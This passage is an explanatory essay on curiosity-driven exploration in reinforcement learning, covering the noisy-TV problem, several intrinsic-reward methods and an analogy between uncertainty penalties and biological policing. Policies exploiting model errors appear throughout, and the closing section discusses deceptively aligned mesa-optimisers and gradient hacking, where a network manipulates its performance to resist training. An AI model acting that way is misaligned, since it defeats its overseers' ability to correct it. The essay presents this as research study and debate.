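The gain is hard to compute. A network may have millions of weights, and nobody can calculate the exact distribution over them, so every practical method relies on an approximation. Hou and colleagues consider these methods too computationally demanding to scale well to camera images. Even if the gain could be computed exactly, the agent would be rewarded for learning any fact, however useless. For example, it could spend a long time learning the colours of a wall of 10,000 tiles in fixed random colours.

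### A random network as the target

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* gives up predicting what happens next. A target network f, whose random weights never change, turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network f̂ learns to reproduce that list. The reward is the remaining error:

r = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

The error is large for observations unlike any in the training data and shrinks as they become familiar. The coin screen shows only two pictures, so f̂ soon learns the right output for both and the reward disappears. The agent still can't predict the next toss, but its reward doesn't depend on doing so. In 2018 the method became the first to beat the average human score in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations.

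This method fails when the noise is varied. A screen showing 100 coins has about 10³⁰ possible pictures, so an agent almost never sees the same one twice. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that a noise button that brought up random photographs trapped agents using this method in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders. Without the button, those agents had done better than agents driven by curiosity about pixels. The reward can also vanish, as it did in a small maze without noise, where an agent explored everything and then stopped exploring.

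### Disagreement between predictors

The variance among the members of an ensemble, which offline methods use to detect missing data, can also serve as a reward. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta proposed this in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019):

r = Var over k of fₖ(s, a)

where fₖ is the k-th predictor. As with the loaded die, the members' forecasts at the coin screen converge, so the reward fades to zero although every toss stays unpredictable.

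An ensemble takes more computation than a single predictor. The ensemble tested in *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had 26.47 million parameters, ten times as many as the single dynamics model used by rival methods.

Ensemble members may also agree before they have learned the right answer. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) tested how well ensembles guide choices between actions with different amounts of noise. A plain ensemble did far worse than one whose members each had a fixed random function added to their output, which keeps their predictions different where data is missing. Training each member on its own sample of the data improved the results further.

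*Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play* (2023) describes how, as an agent plays with objects, disagreement within the ensemble rises when one member learns something new, such as how an object moves. The agent then repeats the behaviour until the other members have learned it too. But if every member wrongly predicts that pushing a block does nothing, they don't disagree, so the agent gets no reward for pushing it. A shared error, which makes the policy overconfident in offline training, can therefore leave part of the environment unexplored when disagreement is the reward.

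### Subtracting the predicted noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues kept a single predictor but gave it a second output, v, that estimates how noisy the next observation will be. The reward is the squared error minus this estimate:

r = (s′ − ŝ′)² − ηv

where ŝ′ is the forecast and η is a weight. For each number it predicts, the network trains to minimise

(s′ − ŝ′)² / 2v + (λ/2) ln v

A larger v reduces the first term but increases the second, and their sum is smallest when v equals the average squared error divided by λ. At the coin screen with λ = 1, v settles at 0.25, and with η = 1 the reward is zero. For Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, however, Mavor-Parker and colleagues set η to 2. With that setting, looking at the coin screen would give the agent a reward of −0.25, so it would learn to avoid noise, not just ignore it.

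In experiments from 2021, the noise button hardly affected this agent in a simple grid of rooms. The agent also beat every other method tested in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders when the button was present, though random network distillation and inverse-dynamics features did better without noise. In Bank Heist, subtracting the predicted noise stopped the car from repeatedly leaving and re-entering the maze. The car then covered more of the maze but scored poorly, because leaving and re-entering had been earning points.

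The network fits v to whatever error remains, and early in training that includes error it could still learn to remove. So v may be high in a new room only because the predictor hasn't learned the room yet. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that v is not guaranteed to match the true noise and may become less reliable as the agent moves further into unfamiliar territory.

### Explaining the outcome afterwards

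*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) starts with a bet on a hidden die. You bet on six and lose. You couldn't have predicted the loss, but afterwards you can infer that the die showed a number from one to five, which under the rules means you lose. If you didn't know the rules, you couldn't make that inference. The paper's reward therefore measures how badly the agent explains an outcome after seeing it.

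One network looks at the whole transition and produces a summary, z, of whatever the agent could not have foreseen. Another network reconstructs the next state from the current state, the action and z. The reward is

r = (1/λ) × reconstruction error + log [p(z | s, a) / p(z)]

The second term is meant to keep z from copying the outcome. In a room where the outcome is predictable but not yet learned, a copy would make reconstruction perfect, but it would also contain information about which room the agent was in, so the second term would become positive. At the coin screen, z only has to record how the coin landed, which is independent of the agent's state and action, so both terms go to zero.

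Jarrett and colleagues added this reward to BYOL-Explore, a strong curious agent from the same year. They tested both versions in a maze where doing nothing filled the view with random pixels. The original agent chose that action endlessly, while the new version explored as well as it had without the noise. Random network distillation also did much worse with the noise. In Montezuma's Revenge, with a setting that sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one, the original agent made almost no progress on curiosity alone, while the new version explored most of the rooms. With the setting off, the two did equally well.

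Jarrett and colleagues' Bank Heist result is harder to interpret. They use score as a stand-in for exploration, and their new agent scored far higher than the original. But in Mavor-Parker and colleagues' experiment, the trapped agent scored higher than the one that explored.

The proof that the reward vanishes also assumes that training finds the best possible networks. In practice, the agent estimates the second term by comparing each z with a limited number of others. With K candidates in all, the estimate cannot exceed log K, so the penalty for copying may be too small when K is small.

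### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues returned to learning progress in September 2025. They define the noisy-TV problem by splitting the next observation into two parts:

o′ = g(s′, a) + ε

The first part is a fixed function of the new state and the action, while ε is noise unrelated to the environment's dynamics. As ε grows, rewards for error or novelty depend increasingly on it.

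Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), avoids using an outcome twice. The predictor trains at intervals, and between updates the agent records the errors the predictor makes. A second network, the *error model*, learns from this record what error the previous version of the predictor would typically make for a given observation and action. The reward is

r = expected log error of the previous predictor − log error of the current predictor

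The current predictor's error is measured on a new outcome that it hasn't trained on. At the coin screen, the old and new errors are both 0.25, so the reward is zero.

Because of the logarithms, LPM rewards relative improvement, so a fall in error from 0.002 to 0.001 earns as much as a fall from 1 to 0.5. In the room where the error halves on every visit, the reward would never fade. Real predictors eventually stop improving, but an agent could spend a long time on refinements too small to matter.

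Hou and colleagues prove, for Gaussian noise and a simplified measure of fit, that the reward is at least proportional to the information gain and that one is zero exactly when the other is. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the theorem doesn't establish this, because a lower bound doesn't guarantee that the transition with the larger reward gives more information. They also show that the error model has to estimate an expected error, because if the agent compared the current predictor with a single earlier one, the reward could be negative even when the predictor had learned something.

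In the test with handwritten digits, where a 0 leads to the same image and a 1 to a random digit, LPM's reward fell to zero for both after about 150 training steps. The method that subtracts predicted noise took about 400 steps and temporarily gave more reward to the random transitions. In a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit, LPM visited the most places when there was a noisy wall (1,434) and when a random photograph appeared whenever the agent idled (1,340). Without noise, EDT, which rewards states that are far in time from those already visited in the episode, did best with 1,276 places, while LPM's reported average implies about 1,269.

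The third test used Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. In the noisy version, an extra control freezes the car and replaces its readings with random numbers. The table gives the percentage of the car's possible positions and speeds that each agent covered, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5 | 67.0 |
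| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| EDT | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Error minus predicted noise | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Inverse-dynamics curiosity | 90.9 | 12.8 |

LPM's performance fell the least when noise was added, but it started well below that of ensemble disagreement. LPM's six-point lead over ensemble disagreement in the noisy version is also uncertain, because LPM's results there varied by more than six points between runs.

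On Atari games, LPM scored highest in four of six comparisons, and the noise button lowered its Space Invaders score by only 3.9 percent. In Montezuma's Revenge it began to score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed at least 40 million. LPM needs only two networks, so it takes less compute than an ensemble. These results make LPM a good choice where noise is expected, but they don't show that it explores better in general.

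### Curiosity-Critic

Bhaskara and Wang published Curiosity-Critic in April 2026. They begin with the aim of making the world model accurate on everything the agent has seen, since training on a new transition can also improve or spoil predictions for old ones. Let eᵢ(θ) be the error on the i-th transition. The ideal reward at step t is the total fall in error, over all transitions so far, that the latest update produced:

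rₜ = Σ over i ≤ t of [eᵢ(θₜ) − eᵢ(θₜ₊₁)]

Computing this directly would mean running the model on the agent's whole history at every step. But suppose one adds up the rewards over all of training, without discounting, and collects the terms that belong to transition i. They are

[eᵢ(θᵢ) − eᵢ(θᵢ₊₁)] + [eᵢ(θᵢ₊₁) − eᵢ(θᵢ₊₂)] + …

Each error after the first appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so everything cancels except the first term and the last. If the error on a transition goes from 1 to 0.5, up to 0.6 and finally down to 0.2, the falls are 0.5, −0.1 and 0.4, which add up to 1 − 0.2. The agent therefore gets the same total if its reward at each step is

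r = error now − error at the end of training

The agent doesn't know the final error, so Bhaskara and Wang replace it with the noise floor of the transition. A small network, the *critic*, learns to estimate this noise floor. Its training target is the world model's error on each transition, measured just after the model has trained on that transition.

Older rewards follow from cruder estimates of the final error. Assuming it is zero gives the raw prediction error, which is the reward in Schmidhuber's 1990 scheme. Inverse-dynamics curiosity also treats it as zero but measures the error in feature space. Using the error after one more update as the estimate gives one-step learning progress. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' reward has a similar form, with the predicted noise as the estimate.

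At the coin screen, the critic learns that an error of 0.25 will remain, and the reward goes to zero. The critic can learn this quickly because it has to predict only the size of the error, not the outcome. If it underestimates the noise, the reward stays positive, the agent keeps coming back, and the critic gets the data it needs to correct itself. Bhaskara and Wang stress this feedback, but it doesn't correct the opposite mistake. If the critic mistakes a learnable place for a noisy one, the reward there is zero and the agent has no reason to return.

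The method's test environment is a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in the left half has its own fixed pattern of 200 black and white pixels, while those in the right half show a new random pattern on every visit. The agent starts on the noisy side of the border and takes 35,000 steps. The table gives the world model's average final error on the learnable cells over five runs, and the share of time the agent spent in those cells late in training.

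| Reward | Error on learnable cells | Time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Random network distillation, given the pixels | 6.84 | 1% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 59% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 | 32% |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 | 43% |
| Random network distillation, given the location | 2.22 | 53% |
| Curiosity-Critic with a lookup table | 1.91 | 32% |
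| Curiosity-Critic with a network | 1.86 | 71% |
| Error minus the true noise level | 1.74 | 95% |

The agent rewarded for raw error soon stopped visiting the learnable half, and its model ended up no better there than an untrained one. Rewarding one-step progress did worse than random movement on average, and in four of the five runs. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to a single update being an unreliable measure of progress, which fits the coin example. Curiosity-Critic took 13,400 steps to bring the error below 3, compared with 34,400 for one-step progress.

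The time each agent spent in the learnable half doesn't fully explain the results. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the visit-count agent's poor result to time wasted on noisy cells. But late in training, the random agent spent more time on those cells than the visit-count agent did and still had less than half its error. The order of visits may also matter, because the model trained on only one observation at a time and could forget earlier ones.

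This small test ran on a laptop, in a single grid without walls, where even random movement easily reaches the learnable half. It did not include ensembles or LPM. Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge they don't yet know how the method behaves with images or in larger environments.

### Adding disagreement instead of subtracting it

All the rewards above can be computed after a real step. In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) argue that rewarding an agent after it visits a place draws it back to places that may no longer be new. Their agent, Plan2Explore, instead uses imagined rollouts to look for places it has not yet visited.

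The agent trains a world model on its experience, along with five small networks that each predict the features of the next image. It then trains an exploration policy entirely in imagined rollouts, where the reward at each step is the variance of the five predictions. It runs this policy in the real environment, adds the new data to its experience and repeats the process.

Sekar and colleagues derive this reward from information gain, which equals the total uncertainty about the next features minus the uncertainty that would remain if the correct weights were known. They assume the amount of noise is the same everywhere, so the remaining uncertainty is constant. Maximising the gain then means maximising the total uncertainty, which is large when the five predictions are far apart.

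Plan2Explore was tested on 20 simulated control tasks, with camera images as its only input. It explored without any task reward, then was given a task and trained a second policy inside the finished world model. This policy did nearly as well as Dreamer, an agent that had received the task reward all along, and better on one hopping task. Another test used a Dreamer agent that had learned to make a simulated cheetah run forwards. Its world model was no more useful for running backwards or doing flips than one built from random movement, while Plan2Explore's worked well for both.

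MOPO and its successors subtract an estimate of uncertainty from the reward, whereas Plan2Explore uses disagreement as the reward. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes almost the same variance at each imagined step, but for an agent that can't collect more data. Whether to add or subtract uncertainty depends on whether the agent can collect data to check its predictions. In the earlier example with three plans, A had a predicted return of 10 and an uncertainty of 1, B had 14 and 6, and C had 12 and 4. No size of penalty made the agent choose C, the best plan. If the agent adds the uncertainty instead, the scores are 11, 20 and 16. It tries B first and gets only 3. After correcting its estimate for B, it tries C and gets 13.

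An agent can also use an ensemble for both purposes. *Learning to Plan Optimistically* (2020) averages the members' predicted returns to keep the policy from exploiting any one model's errors, and adds a bonus for disagreement among the members.

### Whether the policy exploits the uncertainty estimate

Disagreement is computed from trained networks, and Plan2Explore trains its policy to maximize it. If the policy leads the agent to a real state where the ensemble members disagree, the agent collects data there and the disagreement falls. But the world model may also generate states that can't occur in reality. If the members disagree strongly about such a state, the policy could keep pursuing it, because the agent can never collect the data that would settle the disagreement. Plan2Explore also computes derivatives through the world model and the ensemble, which makes small faults in the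 disagreement estimate easier to find.

The evidence on whether this happens is mostly indirect. Plan2Explore's world models were good enough for agents to learn new tasks in them, so exploitation can't have ruined exploration on those benchmarks. Plan2Explore also worked better when it planned ahead than when it could look only one step beyond the recorded data, which suggests that the imagined disagreement was informative.

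*Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play* reports a related case, in which the agent exploited its models' false predictions about objects rather than the disagreement estimate. The agent gets a reward for arranging objects in regular patterns as well as for disagreement among its models. During planning, the models sometimes wrongly predicted that objects would line up, and the agent carried out the actions that were supposed to align them. The attempts failed but still helped exploration, presumably because they produced data where the models were wrong.

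Plan2Explore's clearest known flaw is that it can count the same uncertainty many times. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) points out that an imagined rollout can spend every step at one uncertain junction in a maze and collect the full reward each time. If the disagreement at the junction is 1 and a rollout lasts 15 steps, staying there earns 15, while passing through 15 different places with a disagreement of 0.9 each earns only 13.5. But the agent has only one thing to learn at the junction, and a single real visit might be enough to learn it.

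Their method keeps the same ensemble but subtracts whatever earlier steps in the rollout already cover:

r = log(disagreement + noise allowance − part explained by earlier steps)

With a disagreement of 1 and a noise allowance of 0.1, the quantity in the brackets is 1.1 on the first step at the junction and about 0.19 on the second. It would still be 1.1 at an unrelated place. This agent succeeded about ten times as often as Plan2Explore on one maze task with several rooms, but the two ended up close on another. The new reward also gives less weight to small disagreements, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from removing repetition.

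Joseph and colleagues also added an action that switched on a noisy TV. Methods without an ensemble then almost never succeeded, while their agent and Plan2Explore still solved the tasks. Ensemble disagreement seems to protect against ordinary noise, even when the policy trains on that disagreement in imagination.

As another precaution, *InDRiVE* (2025), which uses ensemble disagreement to explore simulated driving, prevents the ensemble's training from changing the world model. Otherwise, the world model's internal representation could shift to suit the ensemble, and disagreement would no longer reflect only missing data.

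A direct test would compare disagreement along imagined rollouts with the disagreement the same policy encounters in the real environment, much as Spieler and Behnke compared predicted and actual returns. Sekar and colleagues measured how useful the finished world model was for new tasks, which doesn't measure how much of the imagined disagreement was real.

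## Whether ensembles and penalties are a form of policing

In beehives and genomes, some members can gain at the expense of the rest, and biologists call it *policing* when other members stop them. An agent is a little like this when its policy can benefit from a predictor's mistakes and its designer adds penalties to prevent it. No published work seems to compare ensembles or uncertainty penalties with policing, so the comparison has to be tested against what biologists know about it.

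### Honeybees that destroy each other's eggs

Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. In *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989), Ratnieks and Visscher described experiments in which workers discriminated strongly against male eggs laid by other workers. Workers eat these eggs, and only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son.

The usual explanation is relatedness. A worker's relatedness to her own son is 0.5, and to a son of the queen, who is her brother, it is 0.25. To another worker's son it averages

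1/8 + 1/(4n)

if the queen mated with n unrelated males who fathered equal shares of the workers. With one mate this comes to 0.375, with two it is 0.25, and with ten it is 0.15. Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, so a worker passes on more of her genes when a brother takes a nephew's place. She would pass on still more through a son of her own, which makes every worker a potential cheat as well as an enforcer.

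Policing also makes cheating less worthwhile. *Differential Proteomics in Dequeened Honeybee Colonies Reveals Lower Viral Load* reports that workers remove 99 percent of the eggs other workers lay, and attributes the sterility of nearly all workers to this pressure.

Relatedness can't be the whole explanation, though. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (Hammond and Keller, 2004) compared 50 species of ants, bees and wasps. In 43 of them, workers were more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's, so relatedness gave them no reason to police. Yet in 30 of those 43, workers produced less than a tenth of the males. Hammond and Keller conclude that harm to the colony matters too, because a worker that lays eggs and fights for dominance spends less time foraging and rearing the brood. Policing can therefore benefit workers by making the colony more productive.

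### The parliament of genes

Genes can also cheat. *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) defines these elements as stretches of DNA that enhance their own transmission at the expense of other genes in the genome. Normally, each chromosome of a pair has an even chance of ending up in a given egg or sperm. But some X chromosomes in fruit flies carry a gene that kills sperm with a Y chromosome, so males with the gene have mostly daughters, who inherit it. This harms most of the male's other genes, because he produces less sperm and has too many offspring of the more common sex.

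Egbert Leigh argued in the 1970s that the rest of the genome would act like a "parliament of genes" and suppress such cabals. *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019) models when this happens. In the model, a distorting gene pushes a trait away from its best value by an amount k, and a suppressor elsewhere in the genome can silence that gene. The suppressor spreads if silencing reduces the organism's fitness less than the distortion does.

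In one version, distortion reduces the organism's offspring by a fraction k/2 and suppression reduces them by 0.1, so selection favours suppression once k exceeds 0.2. Weaker distorters survive because suppressing them would lose more offspring than it saved. But they tend not to stay weak, because as long as nothing suppresses them, selection in this version favours stronger distortion all the way up to k = 1, well past the point where suppressors spread.

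The parliament also has numbers on its side. Let θ be the share of the genome that benefits from a distortion. If distorters and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, distorters strong enough to provoke suppression cause an average distortion over evolutionary time of about

kθ / (1 − θ)

Scott and West estimate that in human females, the genes that would gain from an excess of daughters make up about 4 percent of the genome. The average distortion would then be about 4 percent of what an unopposed distorter causes.

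### When policing pays

Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, argued that self-restraint among relatives is not enough to build complex societies, and that they also need policing. Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, sets out the model. Each member of a group puts an effort z into competing with its neighbours and an effort a into policing them, at a cost of c per unit of policing. If competing itself costs nothing, a member's fitness is

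w = (1 − ca) × [ā + (1 − ā)z/z̄] × [1 − (1 − ā)z̄]

where the bars mark group averages. The first factor is the member's vigour after paying for policing. The second is its share of the group's resources, which depends on competitiveness only to the extent that policing fails. The third is the success of the group, which unpoliced competition reduces.

Without policing, competition settles at 1 − r, where r is the members' relatedness, and group success is r. Per unit, a small amount of policing then lowers fitness by cr and raises it by r(1 − r), so policing spreads when r < 1 − c. If c is 0.2, for example, it spreads when relatedness is below 0.8. Close relatives already compete less, so policing has less to prevent. This result depends on the model's assumptions, including that policing lowers fitness less where selfishness has already reduced everyone's fitness. *The enforcement of cooperation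 by policing* drops that assumption and finds that selection favours policing only at intermediate relatedness.

Policing can also increase the effort put into cheating. In Frank's model, with a relatedness of 0.25, competitive effort is 0.75 without policing. If policing blocks half of all competition, effort rises to 1.2, although the part that gets through falls to 0.6. Frank describes the difference as effort spent avoiding the police.

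Some bees evade policing. *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* reports that in rare "anarchistic" honeybee lineages, workers lay eggs with high levels of the chemicals that normally mark the queen's eggs. Cape bee workers imitate several of the queen's chemical signals and take over reproduction in colonies of another subspecies. Lineages that escape policing can cause a colony to collapse.

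### Where the comparison holds

In each of these cases, one party gains by harming the group, enforcers benefit from stopping it, enforcement uses resources, and the party has ways to evade it. An uncertainty penalty matches some of these features much better than others.

| | Honeybees | Genes | Uncertainty penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains | A worker that lays eggs | A distorting gene | A policy with an inflated return |
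| Who loses | The other workers | Most of the genome | The designer, who gets a worse policy |
| What stops it | Workers that eat the eggs | Suppressor genes | A rule in the training code |
| Why it exists | It helps enforcers pass on their genes | It helps suppressors spread | The designer wrote it |
| What it costs | Time and effort | Some of the organism's offspring | Good plans that look uncertain |
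| How it fails | Eggs that smell like the queen's | Distorters without a matching suppressor | Errors that all ensemble members share |

Penalties most resemble policing in that both reduce the gain from the behaviour they target. Destroying 99 in 100 of the eggs workers lay leaves a worker little to gain from laying, and a large enough penalty removes the wet route's advantage for the optimiser. MOReL's threshold also resembles the parliament of genes in allowing small deviations and stopping large ones. But in the genome, this tolerance depends on how much distortion and its suppression each reduce fitness, whereas a designer finds MOReL's threshold by trial and error.

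Both kinds of enforcement have drawbacks. A penalty can rule out good but uncertain plans, such as plan C in the earlier example. It also lowers predictions that are already too low, so it is less precise than a suppressor that acts only when its target is present.

The analogy with policing is weaker for evasion. An error that all the ensemble members share escapes the penalty, much as an anarchistic worker bee's egg escapes policing by passing for the queen's. But the bees' disguise spread because it defeated policing, whereas the shared error was in the ensemble before policy training began, so the optimiser only has to favour policies that encounter it.

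### Where the comparison fails

Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019), in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, give a definition that shows what is missing. They write the selfishness that an individual experiences as

y(a) = Σ βᵢ(a) zᵢ(a)

where zᵢ is the selfishness of partner i, βᵢ is how strongly the individual interacts with that partner, and a is its investment in enforcement. The individual can avoid selfish partners, which changes β, or make them less selfish, which changes z. For this to count as enforcement, a higher a must reduce y, and the trait must have evolved at least partly because that reduction benefits the enforcer or its relatives.

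A penalty can satisfy the first condition if y is the amount of exploitation and a is the size of the penalty, but it has nothing corresponding to the second. The ensemble members train to predict recorded transitions, and while their weights are fixed, their prediction loss on those transitions is the same whether or not a policy exploits them. Enforcement lowers performance, but that is a loss to the designer, not to the ensemble members. The members also don't compete with the policy for anything, unlike the enforcers in a beehive, which could cheat too.

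A closer parallel is what Frank calls *domestication*, in which a powerful host controls the organisms living inside it. The bobtail squid takes in bacteria from the sea to light up an organ that helps it hunt and hide. Ågren and colleagues describe how the squid keeps out other species and harms bacteria that don't produce light. It can do this without being related to the bacteria and without their help. An agent's designer is in a similar position, with a stake in the result and far more power than the agent's parts.

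Frank's hosts can police their symbionts in two ways. They can block harmful competition directly, much as a penalty does, or randomise which symbionts get passed on, so that a symbiont no longer gains by outcompeting its neighbours. Randomising resembles ME-TRPO's random choice of an ensemble member for each imagined step. But it benefits hosts only after their symbionts have evolved to compete less, so natural selection may never favour a host that does it. A designer, however, can foresee the benefit and write the rule before training starts.

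### Enforcers that learn

The formula for a penalty usually stays the same during training, whereas suppressors and distorters evolve in response to each other. Some remedies come closer to this coevolution because they learn from what the policy does.

The learned noise estimate of Mavor-Parker and colleagues works more like a measuring instrument than an enforcer. It rises when a curious policy finds a new source of static, but the network that produces the estimate is not rewarded when the policy leaves the static.

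RAMBO's adversarial world model has something like a stake in the outcome, since its training objective improves when the policy's predicted return falls. It also adapts each time the policy changes. But it lowers the predicted return wherever the data doesn't prevent it, whether or not that return was inflated. In this respect it resembles a bee that destroys the queen's eggs along with the workers', which would be a rival rather than an enforcer.

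Refitting the world model to data the policy has just collected may be the closest match to policing. After a skid on the wet tile, refitting reduces the model's prediction error, as its objective requires, and also removes the policy's inflated return. This stops the exploitation, although the model's objective doesn't include stopping it. Ågren and colleagues put comparable cases in biology in a separate category, by-product enforcement. Some worker policing may belong there, if it evolved from competition between egg-laying workers.

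### Opposed losses without interests

In curiosity-driven learning, the conflict looks starker because the policy gains exactly what the predictor loses. Let θ be the predictor's weights, φ the policy's weights and L the expected prediction error. In outline, training repeats two updates,

θ ← θ − α∇L(θ)
φ ← φ + β∇L(φ)

where α and β are step sizes and each gradient is taken only over the weights in brackets. The opposition consists of the minus sign in one line and the plus sign in the other.

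The two updates also have to stay separate. If the policy's update changed θ as well, the predictor would learn to make worse forecasts, since that would also raise the policy's reward. Engineers prevent this by specifying which weights each loss may change, as in InDRiVE. An engineer could make the two networks' objectives agree just by changing a sign.

A gene's "interest" is shorthand for the fact that a gene that gets into more offspring becomes more common, whatever it does to the organism. Nobody has to write that down as an objective. Frank warns that talk of interests can mislead even in biology, because selection favours a suppressor for its immediate advantage and not because the genome as a whole would benefit. The shorthand fits networks even less well, because gradient descent changes a policy that scores badly rather than replacing it with a competitor that has more offspring.

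The evolution strategy in *World Models* is a partial exception, because it selects among settings of the policy's weights. But there, whole policies compete under a score that Ha and Schmidhuber chose, whereas a selfish gene gains an advantage over other genes in the same organism. The world model stays frozen while the policies evolve.

Selection could also act on the policy and predictor as a pair. *Fruit of Preterition* suggests that organisms that cannot avoid cooperating may evolve policing and joint heritability, and so become a new unit of selection. Designers already copy a policy and its world model together, and they tend to keep the agents that work best in reality, so a pair is less likely to be kept if its policy exploits its world model. But this selection can build up defences against exploitation only if designers also breed new agents from the survivors.

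Whether the parts of a conflict can reproduce matters more than whether designers planned it. Geneticists are now engineering selfish elements, called gene drives, to spread useful traits, such as one that makes mosquitoes less able to carry malaria. Although these conflicts are also planned, Ågren and colleagues note that a main concern about gene drives is how easily unplanned suppressors can arise and spread in the wild.

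### Whether a predictor could contain a planner

An unplanned conflict inside an agent would need something that the losses don't describe, such as a predictor that had developed its own goal. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of model-based agents, considers this unlikely. He thinks engineers will probably design a world model's training to search effectively over plausible models of the world, but not over all possible computer programs, as it would have to do to find a self-contained planning agent. Searching over all programs would also be a very inefficient way to produce a planner when the engineers have already built one into the agent.

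Byrnes thinks the main danger from such agents is that the planner, using an accurate world model as intended, will carry out a harmful plan. He thinks a hidden planner in the world model would be fairly easy to guard against.

The contrary case comes from work on learned optimisation. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term *mesa-optimiser* for a trained network that searches for ways to reach some objective. They argued that training may favour such networks because a general search procedure can be a compact way to do well in many situations. *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers*, a popular essay on the idea, compares training to evolution, which selected only for reproduction but produced humans whose own goals match it only roughly. Gradient descent could similarly produce a program with goals of its own, and engineers might notice only that it had become faster or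 more adaptable.

*Genes did misalignment first* discusses *gradient hacking*, in which a mesa-optimiser that had learned that training might change its goal would manipulate its performance to steer the changes. The essay's closest biological match is a selfish cell lineage such as cancer, which resists programmed cell death. Gradient hacking is closer to real conflict than anything between a policy and a penalty, because the network would be working against its own training.

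This argument is strongest for a world model whose record contains the behaviour of people or other agents that plan. Predicting what they will do next can lower the model's error, and may require some planning. Keeping the losses separate doesn't prevent this, since it controls which weights a loss can change but not what computation those weights learn to perform.

Predicting a planner is still different from having a goal. Evolution produced human goals by selecting organisms for the results of their actions. A predictor's training compares its forecasts with what happened and doesn't reward it for making the world easier to predict. The forecasts do affect what the policy does, and so what data comes next, but ordinary training doesn't pass that effect back to the predictor's weights. This favours Byrnes's view for a separately trained world model, though both sides rely on argument rather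 than measurements of trained world models.

The boundary is less clear when a value network scores plans using the world model's predictions. One reply to Byrnes is that a simple value network might learn to rely on the world model's forecasts of how well a plan will serve the agent's goals. The agent would then pursue whatever goals the world model attributed to it, even though that model was trained only to predict. Byrnes disagrees because he thinks the value network would still determine which thoughts and plans count as good, and that past rewards would keep shaping how it evaluates goals, just as they shape how it evaluates everything else.
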